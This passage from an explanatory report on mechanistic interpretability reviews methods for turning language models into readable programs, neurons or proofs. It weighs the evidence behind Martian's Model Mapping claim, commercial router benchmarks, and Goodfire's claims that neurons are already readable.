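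The researchers examined only three circuits this way, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. A later study of single weights, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

The drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the best commercial ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change into the ordinary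 model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked on larger models that others had trained, including Llama-3B, which has about three billion weights. They recorded which earlier tokens each attention head attends to in simple children's stories. Then they gave a language model a summary of the patterns and asked it to write a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

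They score a program by how far its predicted attention overlaps with the real attention:

fit = (sum of the smaller weight in each pair) / (sum of the larger weight in each pair)

Suppose a head spreads its attention over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The smaller of the two weights for each token add up to 0.8, and the larger add up to 1.2. The fit is the first total divided by the second, or 67%. For Llama-3B, the best available program for each head had an average fit of 79%. For GPT-2 small, the average is 69% in the main text but 61% in an appendix. The best program was usually one that the language model had written for a different head.

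Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs do the heads' job by substituting them for heads in the running models, starting with the programs that fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. A 16% rise means that the model assigns the correct next token about 86% of its former probability on average. On multiple-choice questions, the models lost little accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

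The result for multiple-choice questions is weaker than it sounds, because removing the same heads altogether did no more harm than replacing them with programs, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. Perplexity gives better evidence, since the programs did less damage than removal at every level tested in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, they did less damage only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed.

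The programs also cover only where a head attends. The head's weights still determine what information it copies from there, and the feed-forward blocks are unchanged. In GPT-2, the weights that determine attention patterns make up about a sixth of each layer, so even a perfect program for every head would leave most of the model unconverted. If a company truthfully said that it had replaced 40% of a model's attention heads with Python, a customer could easily think that 40% of the model was now code.

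### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

All these tests use samples of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead asked how much an explanation helps to prove that a model is accurate over all possible inputs. A good explanation should allow a short proof and a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy close to the real one.

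"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block, trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without any understanding of how it works. This proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

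The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Knowing some of this structure makes the proof much shorter. For example, the researchers showed that if a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed inputs built from them. Checking only the simple inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

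Using the whole explanation reduces the work to about 2²¹ operations, but the best guarantee reported for these shorter proofs averages 70.2%. The guarantee falls because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, not because the models are less accurate. The proof is a demanding test of faithfulness because, unlike an ordinary ablation, it in effect gives the unexplained parts whatever values would do most harm. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same kind, models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds.

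Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it can grade any causal-mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, whichever technique produced it. In principle, a buyer could use it to compare two companies' explanations of the same model. If the proofs are equally long, the explanation that guarantees higher accuracy is better.

An explanation approximates several matrices that the model multiplies together, and each approximation is slightly off. The real combined error is small, but unless researchers know why the errors don't reinforce one another, their proof must allow for errors that do. Allowing for this made some guarantees worthless even in these one-layer models. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead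 of proofs about the worst case.

### How far this is from a commercial model

| Approach | Largest model | What it had learned | What became readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiling to RASP | 4 layers, about 3 million weights | One algorithmic task or formal language | The whole computation, with some learned functions left in |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Python code | Small circuits for 20 simple choices, three of them studied in detail |
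| Python for attention heads | About 3 billion weights | General text | Where some of the heads attend |
| Compact proofs | 1 layer, about 8,000 weights | The largest of four numbers | The whole method, roughly |

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights, more than 50,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the decompiling experiments. The difference in task matters at least as much, because each decompiled model had learned one procedure with a definite right answer, while a commercial model uses the same weights to write letters, translate, code and recall facts. Of the approaches in the table, the one applied to the largest model explained the smallest part of its model.

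Some of the obstacles might be overcome with more labor or computing power. The astronomical length of an exact translation doesn't matter if pruning in stages can avoid writing it out. The decompiler handles only GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most newer models don't use, but someone could presumably extend it. A researcher needs a day per circuit, which is too long for a model with millions of circuits, though AI agents may greatly reduce the labor. More computing power would also allow larger weight-sparse models, even if they never became competitive products.

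Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. A model that has learned a million unrelated facts cannot become a short program, because the program would have to list them. The program might still be readable, as a database is, if the facts were separate from the code that uses them, but nobody has shown that a language model can be divided in this way. A model may also get its answers from many overlapping rules of thumb, and then a faithful program would be as hard to read as the weights. And if there is no short explanation of why small errors stay small, there will be no short proof of a large model's accuracy, however well people understand its parts.

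Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program. They find it plausible, but have not tested, that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, since the two heads that continue a repeated pattern also occur in large models. A company that wanted to show real progress could start by publishing a program for one procedure inside a commercial model, such as matching brackets in code, and letting outsiders look for inputs on which the program and the model disagree.

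## Martian's claim to turn black boxes into readable structures

In 2023, Martian presented the router it sells as a product of mechanistic interpretability. In a press release of November 15, reproduced in AIwire's *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023), Martian attributed the router to a technique called Model Mapping. It wrote that the technique unpacks language models from black boxes "into a more interpretable architecture", and called this "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

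According to the release, Model Mapping converts models into forms that are simpler and easier to study. The only example is tentative: models "might be converted from numbers in matrices to human-readable programs". But Martian then wrote that the technique lets it understand models more deeply than was previously possible, and that the router was the first tool it had built this way. A customer could reasonably conclude that Martian had already converted some models and that the router relied on the results.

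In the trade press, SiliconANGLE's *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology* (2023) repeated the description. It also quoted Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, who was less impressed by the novelty. He said many large companies had already built their own software to decide which model should answer a query. His comments were about the router, not about converting models into programs.

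### How the description changed

The founders, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, described the conversion differently in an interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley. The undated interview is probably from March 2024, because they mention new Claude models released the week before. They asked readers to imagine turning a transformer into a readable computer program that engineers could debug, test and formally verify. They said, "At Martian, this is exactly what we're working towards." They added that a colleague was developing ways to extract features and algorithms from transformers. These methods would improve the router in the short term and "ultimately" allow Martian to decompile transformers into transparent code.

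So a few months after the launch, decompiling was a goal. The founders still said that interpretability research was "powering our model router today", but they did not say which findings the router used or how much those findings helped.

Two of Martian's blog posts explained how the conversion was supposed to work. According to Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, a third-party summary of one of them, Martian planned to use functors, a concept from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things relate and combine. A functor F translates steps in one system into steps in another and preserves the way they combine. If a model performs step f and then step g, the translation must satisfy

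F(f followed by g) = F(f) followed by F(g)

This requirement is sensible because it lets people translate a model piece by piece, but it doesn't make the translation accurate. A functor that translates every step as "do nothing" also satisfies the equation, since doing nothing twice is still doing nothing. Anyone who claims to have mapped a model this way therefore has to show separately that the result behaves like the model. *Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, includes such a check in its own category-theoretic framework. Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, which summarises the other post, says model mapping "seeks to" turn models into program-like structures.

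*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Upadhyay, several Martian employees and outside researchers, argues for combining many specialised models instead of relying on a few very large ones. "Judge" models would score the others for qualities such as accuracy, legality and lack of bias, and routers would use the scores to choose among them. Quirke and colleagues write that this approach identifies what models do well "rather than how they work internally". They also promise more transparency, but only about how each model performs and which one answered. The paper proposes a general framework, so it does not prove that Martian's 2023 router ignored the models' internals, but it does show that Martian's own researchers think a router can work without them.

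In December 2025, Martian announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. In the announcement, Martian listed four problems that a sceptic could reasonably raise and adopted them as the most important in the field: current methods don't generalise, aren't useful, give incomplete explanations and don't scale to the largest models. It also wrote that researchers lack a clear answer to what makes an explanation correct rather than just correlated with the model's behaviour.

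If Martian could already convert commercial language models into faithful programs, it would have solved at least the problem of scale, and it would be strange not to mention this when offering other people a million dollars to make progress on that problem. The announcement fits a company that was still looking for the method much better than one that had had it for two years. This is an inference, and Martian did write that it had work of its own to share in the coming months. By May 2026, Martian's home page, *Understanding Intelligence*, no longer mentioned Model Mapping.

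### What the original claim contains

The release combines a claim about research with a claim about a product. Together they amount to five propositions:

1. By November 2023, Martian could convert language models into simpler, readable forms.
2. The converted forms worked the same way as the original models.
3. The method covered the models that the router chose between.
4. The router used what Martian learned from the conversions.
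5. The router did better than any single model.

The only evidence in the release concerns the router's performance. Ginsberg said that in the company's tests, routing between several models had beaten GPT-4 on openai/evals, a collection of tests that OpenAI publishes, but he gave no scores. A month later, Martian posted that it was sharing code that anyone could use to replicate the result. In the interview, the founders said that GPT-4 had answered about 70% of questions about a customer's data correctly, while the router reached 95% at an eightieth of the cost.

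Even if all these results are right, they show only that the router chose well, not that Martian had converted a model or that a conversion helped the router.

### Is there a converted model?

The release, the interview, the position paper and the prize announcement contain no converted model, recovered program or faithfulness score, and neither of Plushcap's summaries mentions one. Martian may have results that are private or published elsewhere. But a buyer can't inspect a private result, so the first two propositions remain unproven.

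The state of the field also makes a literal reading unlikely. In 2026, Huang and colleagues recovered short programs from ordinarily trained transformers, but their largest models had four layers and each had learned a single task. Martian would have had to be years ahead of everyone else, and to have said very little about it, to have converted models like GPT-4 by 2023.

The claim could be true under a looser reading, in which "simpler and easier to study" describes something like a table of how often each model succeeds at coding, translation or arithmetic. Such a table would help a router, and anybody could read it. But it would summarise the models' behaviour, so it would not be mechanistic interpretability under any of the technical definitions discussed earlier, including the broad one.

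### Could Martian have examined GPT-4?

OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights. Its customers send text and get back text and, at most, the probabilities of some tokens. The release nevertheless uses GPT-4 as its main example of a model the router can call when a query needs it.

Martian does not mention special access to closed models in any of its statements, so it could probably study GPT-4 only through its outputs, and any information the router had about GPT-4 probably came from testing that model. Martian could have examined the insides of open models and applied general lessons to closed ones, but that would not turn GPT-4 itself into a readable structure.

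Martian's founders said in the interview that they had seen large gains from routing even when they used only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies kept the weights of their commercial models secret. If Martian had no special access, these gains show that its router could succeed without information about the internals of the models it chose between.

### Does good routing require understanding?

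Martian had an argument that would link its router to interpretability even without a published conversion. Ginsberg said in the release that routing is "fundamentally about understanding how [models] work: what makes them succeed or fail". In the interview, the founders added that routing well requires predicting how a model will perform without running it, and that this takes a deep understanding of the model. If they are right, a good router is evidence of that understanding.

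The argument uses "how they work" in two senses. A manager may know from experience that one accountant makes mistakes with foreign currencies, without knowing how that accountant thinks. Knowing when a model fails is enough for routing. Mechanistic interpretability also has to identify which computation inside the model causes the failure.

The argument could still hold if, in practice, nobody could predict failures well without knowing their internal causes. A very simple kind of router provides a test. A nearest-neighbour router keeps a record of past queries and of how each model did on them. For a new query, it takes these steps:

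1. Turn the query into a vector with a standard text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors.
2. Find the most similar past queries, for example the nearest 100.
3. Average each model's score and cost on those queries.
4. Choose the model with the highest value of score − λ × cost, where λ says how much the customer cares about money.

Suppose model A answered 90 of the 100 similar queries correctly at 1 cent each, and model B answered 80 correctly at 0.1 cents each. If λ is 0.05 for each cent spent, A's value is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and B's is 0.80 − 0.005 = 0.795, so the router chooses A. If λ is 0.2, the values are 0.70 and 0.78, so it chooses B. The calculation doesn't use either model's weights or activations.

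*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared this method with routers that learn from data, including several types of neural network. In one set of experiments, each router predicted every model's score and cost. Li then varied λ and measured the area under the curve of performance against cost, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Router | Average over ten text benchmarks |
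|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.4 |
| Nearest neighbours (100) | 52.7 |
| Best learned router | 53.1 |
| Perfect choice for every query | 64.9 |

Looking up similar queries (nearest neighbours) achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice, and the best learned router, a linear formula applied to the query's vector, achieved only slightly more. When Li trained routers to pick a model directly instead of predicting scores, nearest neighbours scored 39.8 and the best learned router 43.3, on a different scale. So lookup isn't always best, but a router can do well without using any information about how the models work inside.

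Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMRouterBench*, which covers 33 models and 21 datasets. The leading routers for small models performed about equally well, including one that only groups similar queries and needs no neural-network training. Replacing the text-embedding model with a much weaker one made little difference. The best routers did about as well as a rule that sends each dataset to the model that does best on it, so they may have learned little more than which model is good at maths and which at code.

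These routers did much worse when success depended on the strengths of particular models. For 410 of the test queries, at most three of the 20 small models gave the right answer. Two of the leading routers picked a successful model on fewer than a quarter of these queries. Random choice would have succeeded on at most 15%, so the routers had learned something.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) gives a similar explanation of why routers stop improving. On hard queries, the routers it studied kept choosing the model with the best overall record, although correct answers were spread much more evenly across the models. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that routers with generous budgets increasingly choose the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do as well.

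### How commercial routers perform

The claim that a router beats any single model also needs testing, whatever information the router uses. Li and colleagues tested one commercial product, OpenRouter's automatic router. Its average accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's, the best single model in the comparison. OpenRouter chose from its own pool of models, so the result depends on that pool as well as on how well the router chose. Some academic routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, and some matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Martian's general idea that routing can beat a single model is therefore sound, but a customer can't assume that any given product does so.

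Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, applied a tougher comparison to six commercial routers, from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, vLLM, Not Diamond, Nadir and Orca. In August 2026, they sent these routers 800 questions in 14 settings. For each setting, they calculated how well a customer would have done by choosing at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that cost the same as the router.

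None of the routers beat the random choice. They fell short by 1 to 10.5 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant in every setting except vLLM's. Wang and colleagues had fitted vLLM's router to their own training data. Azure's router, for example, answered 72.8% of the questions correctly in its balanced setting, for about $16 per thousand questions. The random choice would have answered about 81% correctly for the same money.

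The comparison is somewhat harsh because Wang and colleagues knew how 26 models had performed, whereas a customer would first have to find out which two to choose. Some of the routers also have other aims. OpenRouter's follows what its users choose most often, and vLLM's has no way of saving money. But no router won even when Wang and colleagues limited the random choice to models the router already offered. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that two other commercial routers, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's, had limitations similar to those of open-source routers.

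None of these studies tested Martian's router, which could be better or worse than the others. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) included it, but tested whether an attacker could change a router's choice by adding text to a query, not how accurate the router was. The evidence against other companies' routers justifies asking Martian for a comparison, but it doesn't show that Martian's router fails.

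### A good score can come from the wrong clues

Suppose Martian's router did win such a comparison. Even then, its score might not mean that it recognised which queries were hard for which models. Wang and colleagues show why with a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

If a cheap model has ability 0 and an expensive one has ability 2, they answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly 27% and 73% of the time, a gain of 46 percentage points for the expensive model. On a question of difficulty 5, they succeed about 1% and 5% of the time, a gain of only 4 points. A router designed to get the most correct answers from a given budget should therefore avoid using the expensive model on the hardest questions.

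A router can also save money by using the expensive model where answers are short. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a fifth of the questions to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one. Giving the expensive model the hardest fifth produced higher accuracy, but giving it the fifth with the shortest answers came within 1.6 percentage points at 1.5% of the price. A router could therefore get an excellent score by predicting answer length, which has little to do with why a model succeeds or fails.

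These shortcuts may be acceptable to a customer who wants cheap, accurate answers. They are a problem only for someone who cites the score as evidence that the router's makers understand the models.

### Routers that do look inside a model

Routing and interpretability partly overlap, because some routers read activations. LLM Switchboard's *Routing research*, a vendor's reading list, describes one that NVIDIA published in March 2026. At its best, it closed about 46% of the gap to a perfect router. Wang and colleagues used the same method to build their own router. They ran each query through Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, and trained a small network to predict from Qwen's activations how likely other models were to fail. Opus 5 received the queries that looked hard, and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the others.

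The router chose between Gemini and Opus, using activations from a third model, Qwen, as it processed a question to predict whether each of the two could answer it. A vendor could truthfully say that such a router "uses the internals of language models", and a customer might easily think this meant the internals of the models it routes to.

The router also had trouble generalising. Given two questions of different difficulty from familiar categories, the predictor put them in the right order about 80% of the time. When Wang and colleagues withheld a category from training, such as maths or coding, and then tested the predictor on it, the figure across all categories fell to about 56%, close to chance. The predictor did better at ordering questions from the same source. The router was no more accurate than choosing between the two models at random for the same cost, partly because the models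 were so close in ability that there was little to gain.

Martian's own writing suggests why the drop matters. In the prize announcement, Martian wrote that "the advantage of explanation over prediction is generalization", and compared this to the advantage of knowing Newton's laws over building bridges by trial and error. On its home page, Martian also credits theory with separating prediction from understanding. This is a good standard, and it undermines the argument from 2023. By that standard, a router that works only on queries like those in its records has predicted results but not explained them.

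### What Martian has contributed

Martian carries out and pays for interpretability research. Plushcap lists a post on K-Steering, a method for controlling several of a language model's behaviours at once, and one on a grant for "purging corrupted capabilities" across language models. Martian's researchers have also worked on activation transfer, which carries an intervention from one model to another by translating between their activations. Steering and activation transfer both require access to a model's internals, so they are much closer to mechanistic interpretability than the router is, but neither turns a model into a program.

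The company has also published evidence unfavorable to its product. Upadhyay co-authored RouterBench, a 2024 benchmark for routers. Wang and colleagues report that none of the learned routers tested in RouterBench beat a random mixture of the best single models. Martian is also candid in its prize announcement, where it asks entrants to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as probes and prompting, not only with other interpretability methods.

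Martian's founders argue that companies selling powerful models have a reason to spend their money on making the models more powerful. They say Martian has a reason to fund research into understanding models because its product improves as people understand them better. Its home page similarly describes products as the way to fund compute-intensive research. The founders' argument does not depend on whether the router uses interpretability today.

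Revenue from a router can pay for research, and a million-dollar prize is a real contribution. It is less certain that the router gives Martian a commercial reason to fund interpretability. If a lookup of past queries works almost as well as anything else, a router company that wants to improve its product may do better to collect more test results or choose its models more carefully. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of models determined nearly all of the accuracy. The founders were also wrong to say in the interview that nobody else would do this research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both sell language models, have published a great deal of it. Martian may well keep funding interpretability because its founders care about it, but that is a weaker guarantee than a commercial need.

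### Evidence that would establish the claim

To show that Model Mapping works, Martian could start with one language model whose weights are public. It would publish the resulting readable program and state which behaviours and inputs the program covers. Outsiders would then compare the program with the model on new inputs, using interchange interventions as well as ordinary runs. To extend the claim to GPT-4 or any other closed model, Martian would have to show that the developer gave it access to the model's internals. To show that the claim was true in 2023, Martian would need to produce a conversion dated before the launch, since a successful conversion today would not be evidence of what it could do then.

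Showing that the program helps the router takes a separate experiment. Martian could build two routers with the same training queries, choice of models and budget, and give only one of them the information from Model Mapping. A third router would receive this information assigned to the wrong models. If the correct information helps and the mismatched information doesn't, Model Mapping contributes to the routing. The comparison should also include a nearest-neighbour router and a random choice between two good models, because a router that performs worse than both would be of little use to a customer, even if Model Mapping improved it.

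The most convincing result would be a correct prediction that could not be made from records of past queries. For example, a program recovered from an open model might show that the model adds up a column of figures by tracking only the last 20 entries. Martian could then predict that the model will fail on longer columns, and route those queries elsewhere before anyone had seen it fail. A nearest-neighbour router could do this only after such failures appeared in its records. If the program is right, changing the part of the model that sets the limit should also change the length at which the errors begin.

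## Readable neurons and built-in concepts: the claims of Goodfire and Guide Labs

Goodfire and Guide Labs have published much more detailed evidence than Martian, and they disagree about whether existing models can be read reliably. Researchers at Goodfire say people can read the neurons of existing language models almost as they are. Guide Labs considers explanations of existing models unreliable and says developers have to build readability in from the start. If Goodfire is right, its finding helps people who already use a model with public weights, whereas Guide Labs' method requires them to switch to one the company has trained.

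### The case against superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the article that described a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks he and others misread the early evidence for superposition.

If a network uses superposition, it puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they don't interfere, so the mixture on any one neuron is close to arbitrary. Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts by detecting a single pattern and extends to related ones, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

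Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from image models. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

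He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mixed unrelated things for lack of space, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary neurons. Cammarata found that their neurons covered broader categories instead, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. This is a good test because the two theories predict different results, although it relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. The networks were image classifiers, so the test can't settle what happens in language models.

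### What the 90% figure counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the running vector:

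activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

If the gate is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when the other number is 3 and about −5.3 when it is −3. If the gate is −2, the activations are much smaller, about −0.7 and 0.7. These four combinations of signs can have quite different functions, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope*, which describes a tool for examining such neurons.

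Treating the poles separately is reasonable, but it makes a high score easier to reach. A neuron that responds to tax law when its activation is positive and to birds when it is negative counts as two poles that each respond to one concept. Someone who counted whole neurons would call it polysemantic.

The result also depends on how many weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score, and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

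The scores from 2023 were far lower. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons, and about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

The models, the tools and the standard all changed between those scores and the 90% estimate. Separating their effects would require applying the new audit to the old models and the old scoring rules to Qwen3-32B. Ordinary neurons can still score badly on a stricter procedure. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a small language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Neurons in a model built to be sparse scored 0.866, 43% higher than neurons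 in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary neurons therefore scored about 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5. Cammarata used a different model and describer, so this result doesn't refute him, but it shows how much such scores depend on the set-up.

The 90% figure would be easy to test blind. Raters who don't know the hypothesis would read passages from a mix of real and fake poles. Each fake would combine the strongest passages of two real poles. If the raters often found "one main job" in the fakes, the standard would be too loose.

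### How few neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for each token

The following month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. A component called a router, unrelated to the kind of router Martian sells, picks a few experts for each token. One more expert, the shared expert, is always on.

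For each token in each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by a modest 2.9%. If the original loss was 2.0, it rose to about 2.06, and the probability the model gave the correct next token fell to about 94% of its former value on average. On the earlier assumption that doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 4%, this increase is like training the model with about 60% of the compute.

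The experiment shows that most neurons matter very little for any one token. It does not show that the model could do without them, since the strongest 320 change from token to token, or that the remaining neurons are readable.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, which the researchers did not touch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts it and finds that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping the strongest 12% limited the rise in loss to 2.9%. So Goodfire's figure makes the model look sparser than it is, but the basic finding holds.

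inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 public models need on each token to stay within the same limit. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number still rose, because the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
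| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These models are not mixtures of experts, so all their neurons are available for every token. To account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model with this precision, a reader would have to consider 286,000 activations, even if each one were clear. Explaining a particular answer may require far fewer. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

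Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective because each expert receives presorted text. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the model sent to that expert. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

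### What Goodfire's neuron descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues also changed what it means for a neuron to have one job. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than checking whether the passages that activate it look alike. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

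This definition is closer to a mechanistic explanation than a list of passages is, because it concerns causes and effects inside the model. But the number of modes depends on the clustering method's settings, and a lenient setting would give almost everything one mode. The study therefore runs the same analysis on random directions in activation space, each of which mixes many neurons and so should have no simple role of its own. If random directions had just as few modes as neurons, the low count would come from the method. Clearly fewer modes for neurons would mean that the model's computation is organised around individual neurons more than around arbitrary mixtures of them.

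A buyer should therefore compare the neurons' score with that of random directions, not look at it alone. Even a large gap wouldn't show that neurons are more readable than features trained to be readable. The buyer should still ask for the comparison with an untrained model described earlier.

AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but text about Colorado is easier to tell from random text about cooking or football than from text about Utah. The 95% figure also doesn't measure what share of predicted firings would be real in ordinary text, where most neurons seldom fire strongly.

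The simulation test is more demanding because it involves an intervention. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it is strongly active, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could undo:

share recovered = (L ablated − L simulated) / (L ablated − L best possible)

The result was 73% of the best possible recovery. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss on some tokens from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible restoration lowers it to 2.02. A simulation that achieves 73% of that 0.08 reduction lowers the loss to about 2.042, which reverses 58% of the increase caused by the ablation. A customer should therefore ask for both percentages.

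In another test, models used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because the descriptions had to lead to examples beyond those the researchers had found. The result confirms that each of these descriptions names something that activates its neuron, but other things might activate the neuron too.

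These description tests concern one neuron at a time. If someone replaced thousands of neurons with simulations at once, the errors could accumulate, as they did when Anthropic's replacement models covered many layers. Tigges and colleagues also restrict their strongest claims to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They have good evidence of some causal parts and of descriptions that predict them, but this is far from an equivalent readable program. Cammarata wrote that models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results and that the companion paper would cover them in more detail. According to inneratom-ai, however, all of that paper's sparsity numbers come from one model.

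### Independent evidence about neurons

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons, with some limits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running vector, so its effect can be consistent even when its inputs vary. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

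Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic (Shone through its Fellows Program), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but they also mean that reading one neuron seldom explains a whole answer.

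*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests practical uses of neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their advantage over sparse autoencoders is that they need no extra training.

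Neurons may still leave out concepts that learned features capture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are trained sparse substitutes for feed-forward blocks. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, and the strongest neuron activations explained most of the computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder features. The transcoder features that did not copy neurons varied between training runs and did not closely match the block's own computation, but they represented many additional concepts that people could understand. So a list of neurons is probably a more faithful description of the feed-forward blocks, but an incomplete description of the model's concepts.

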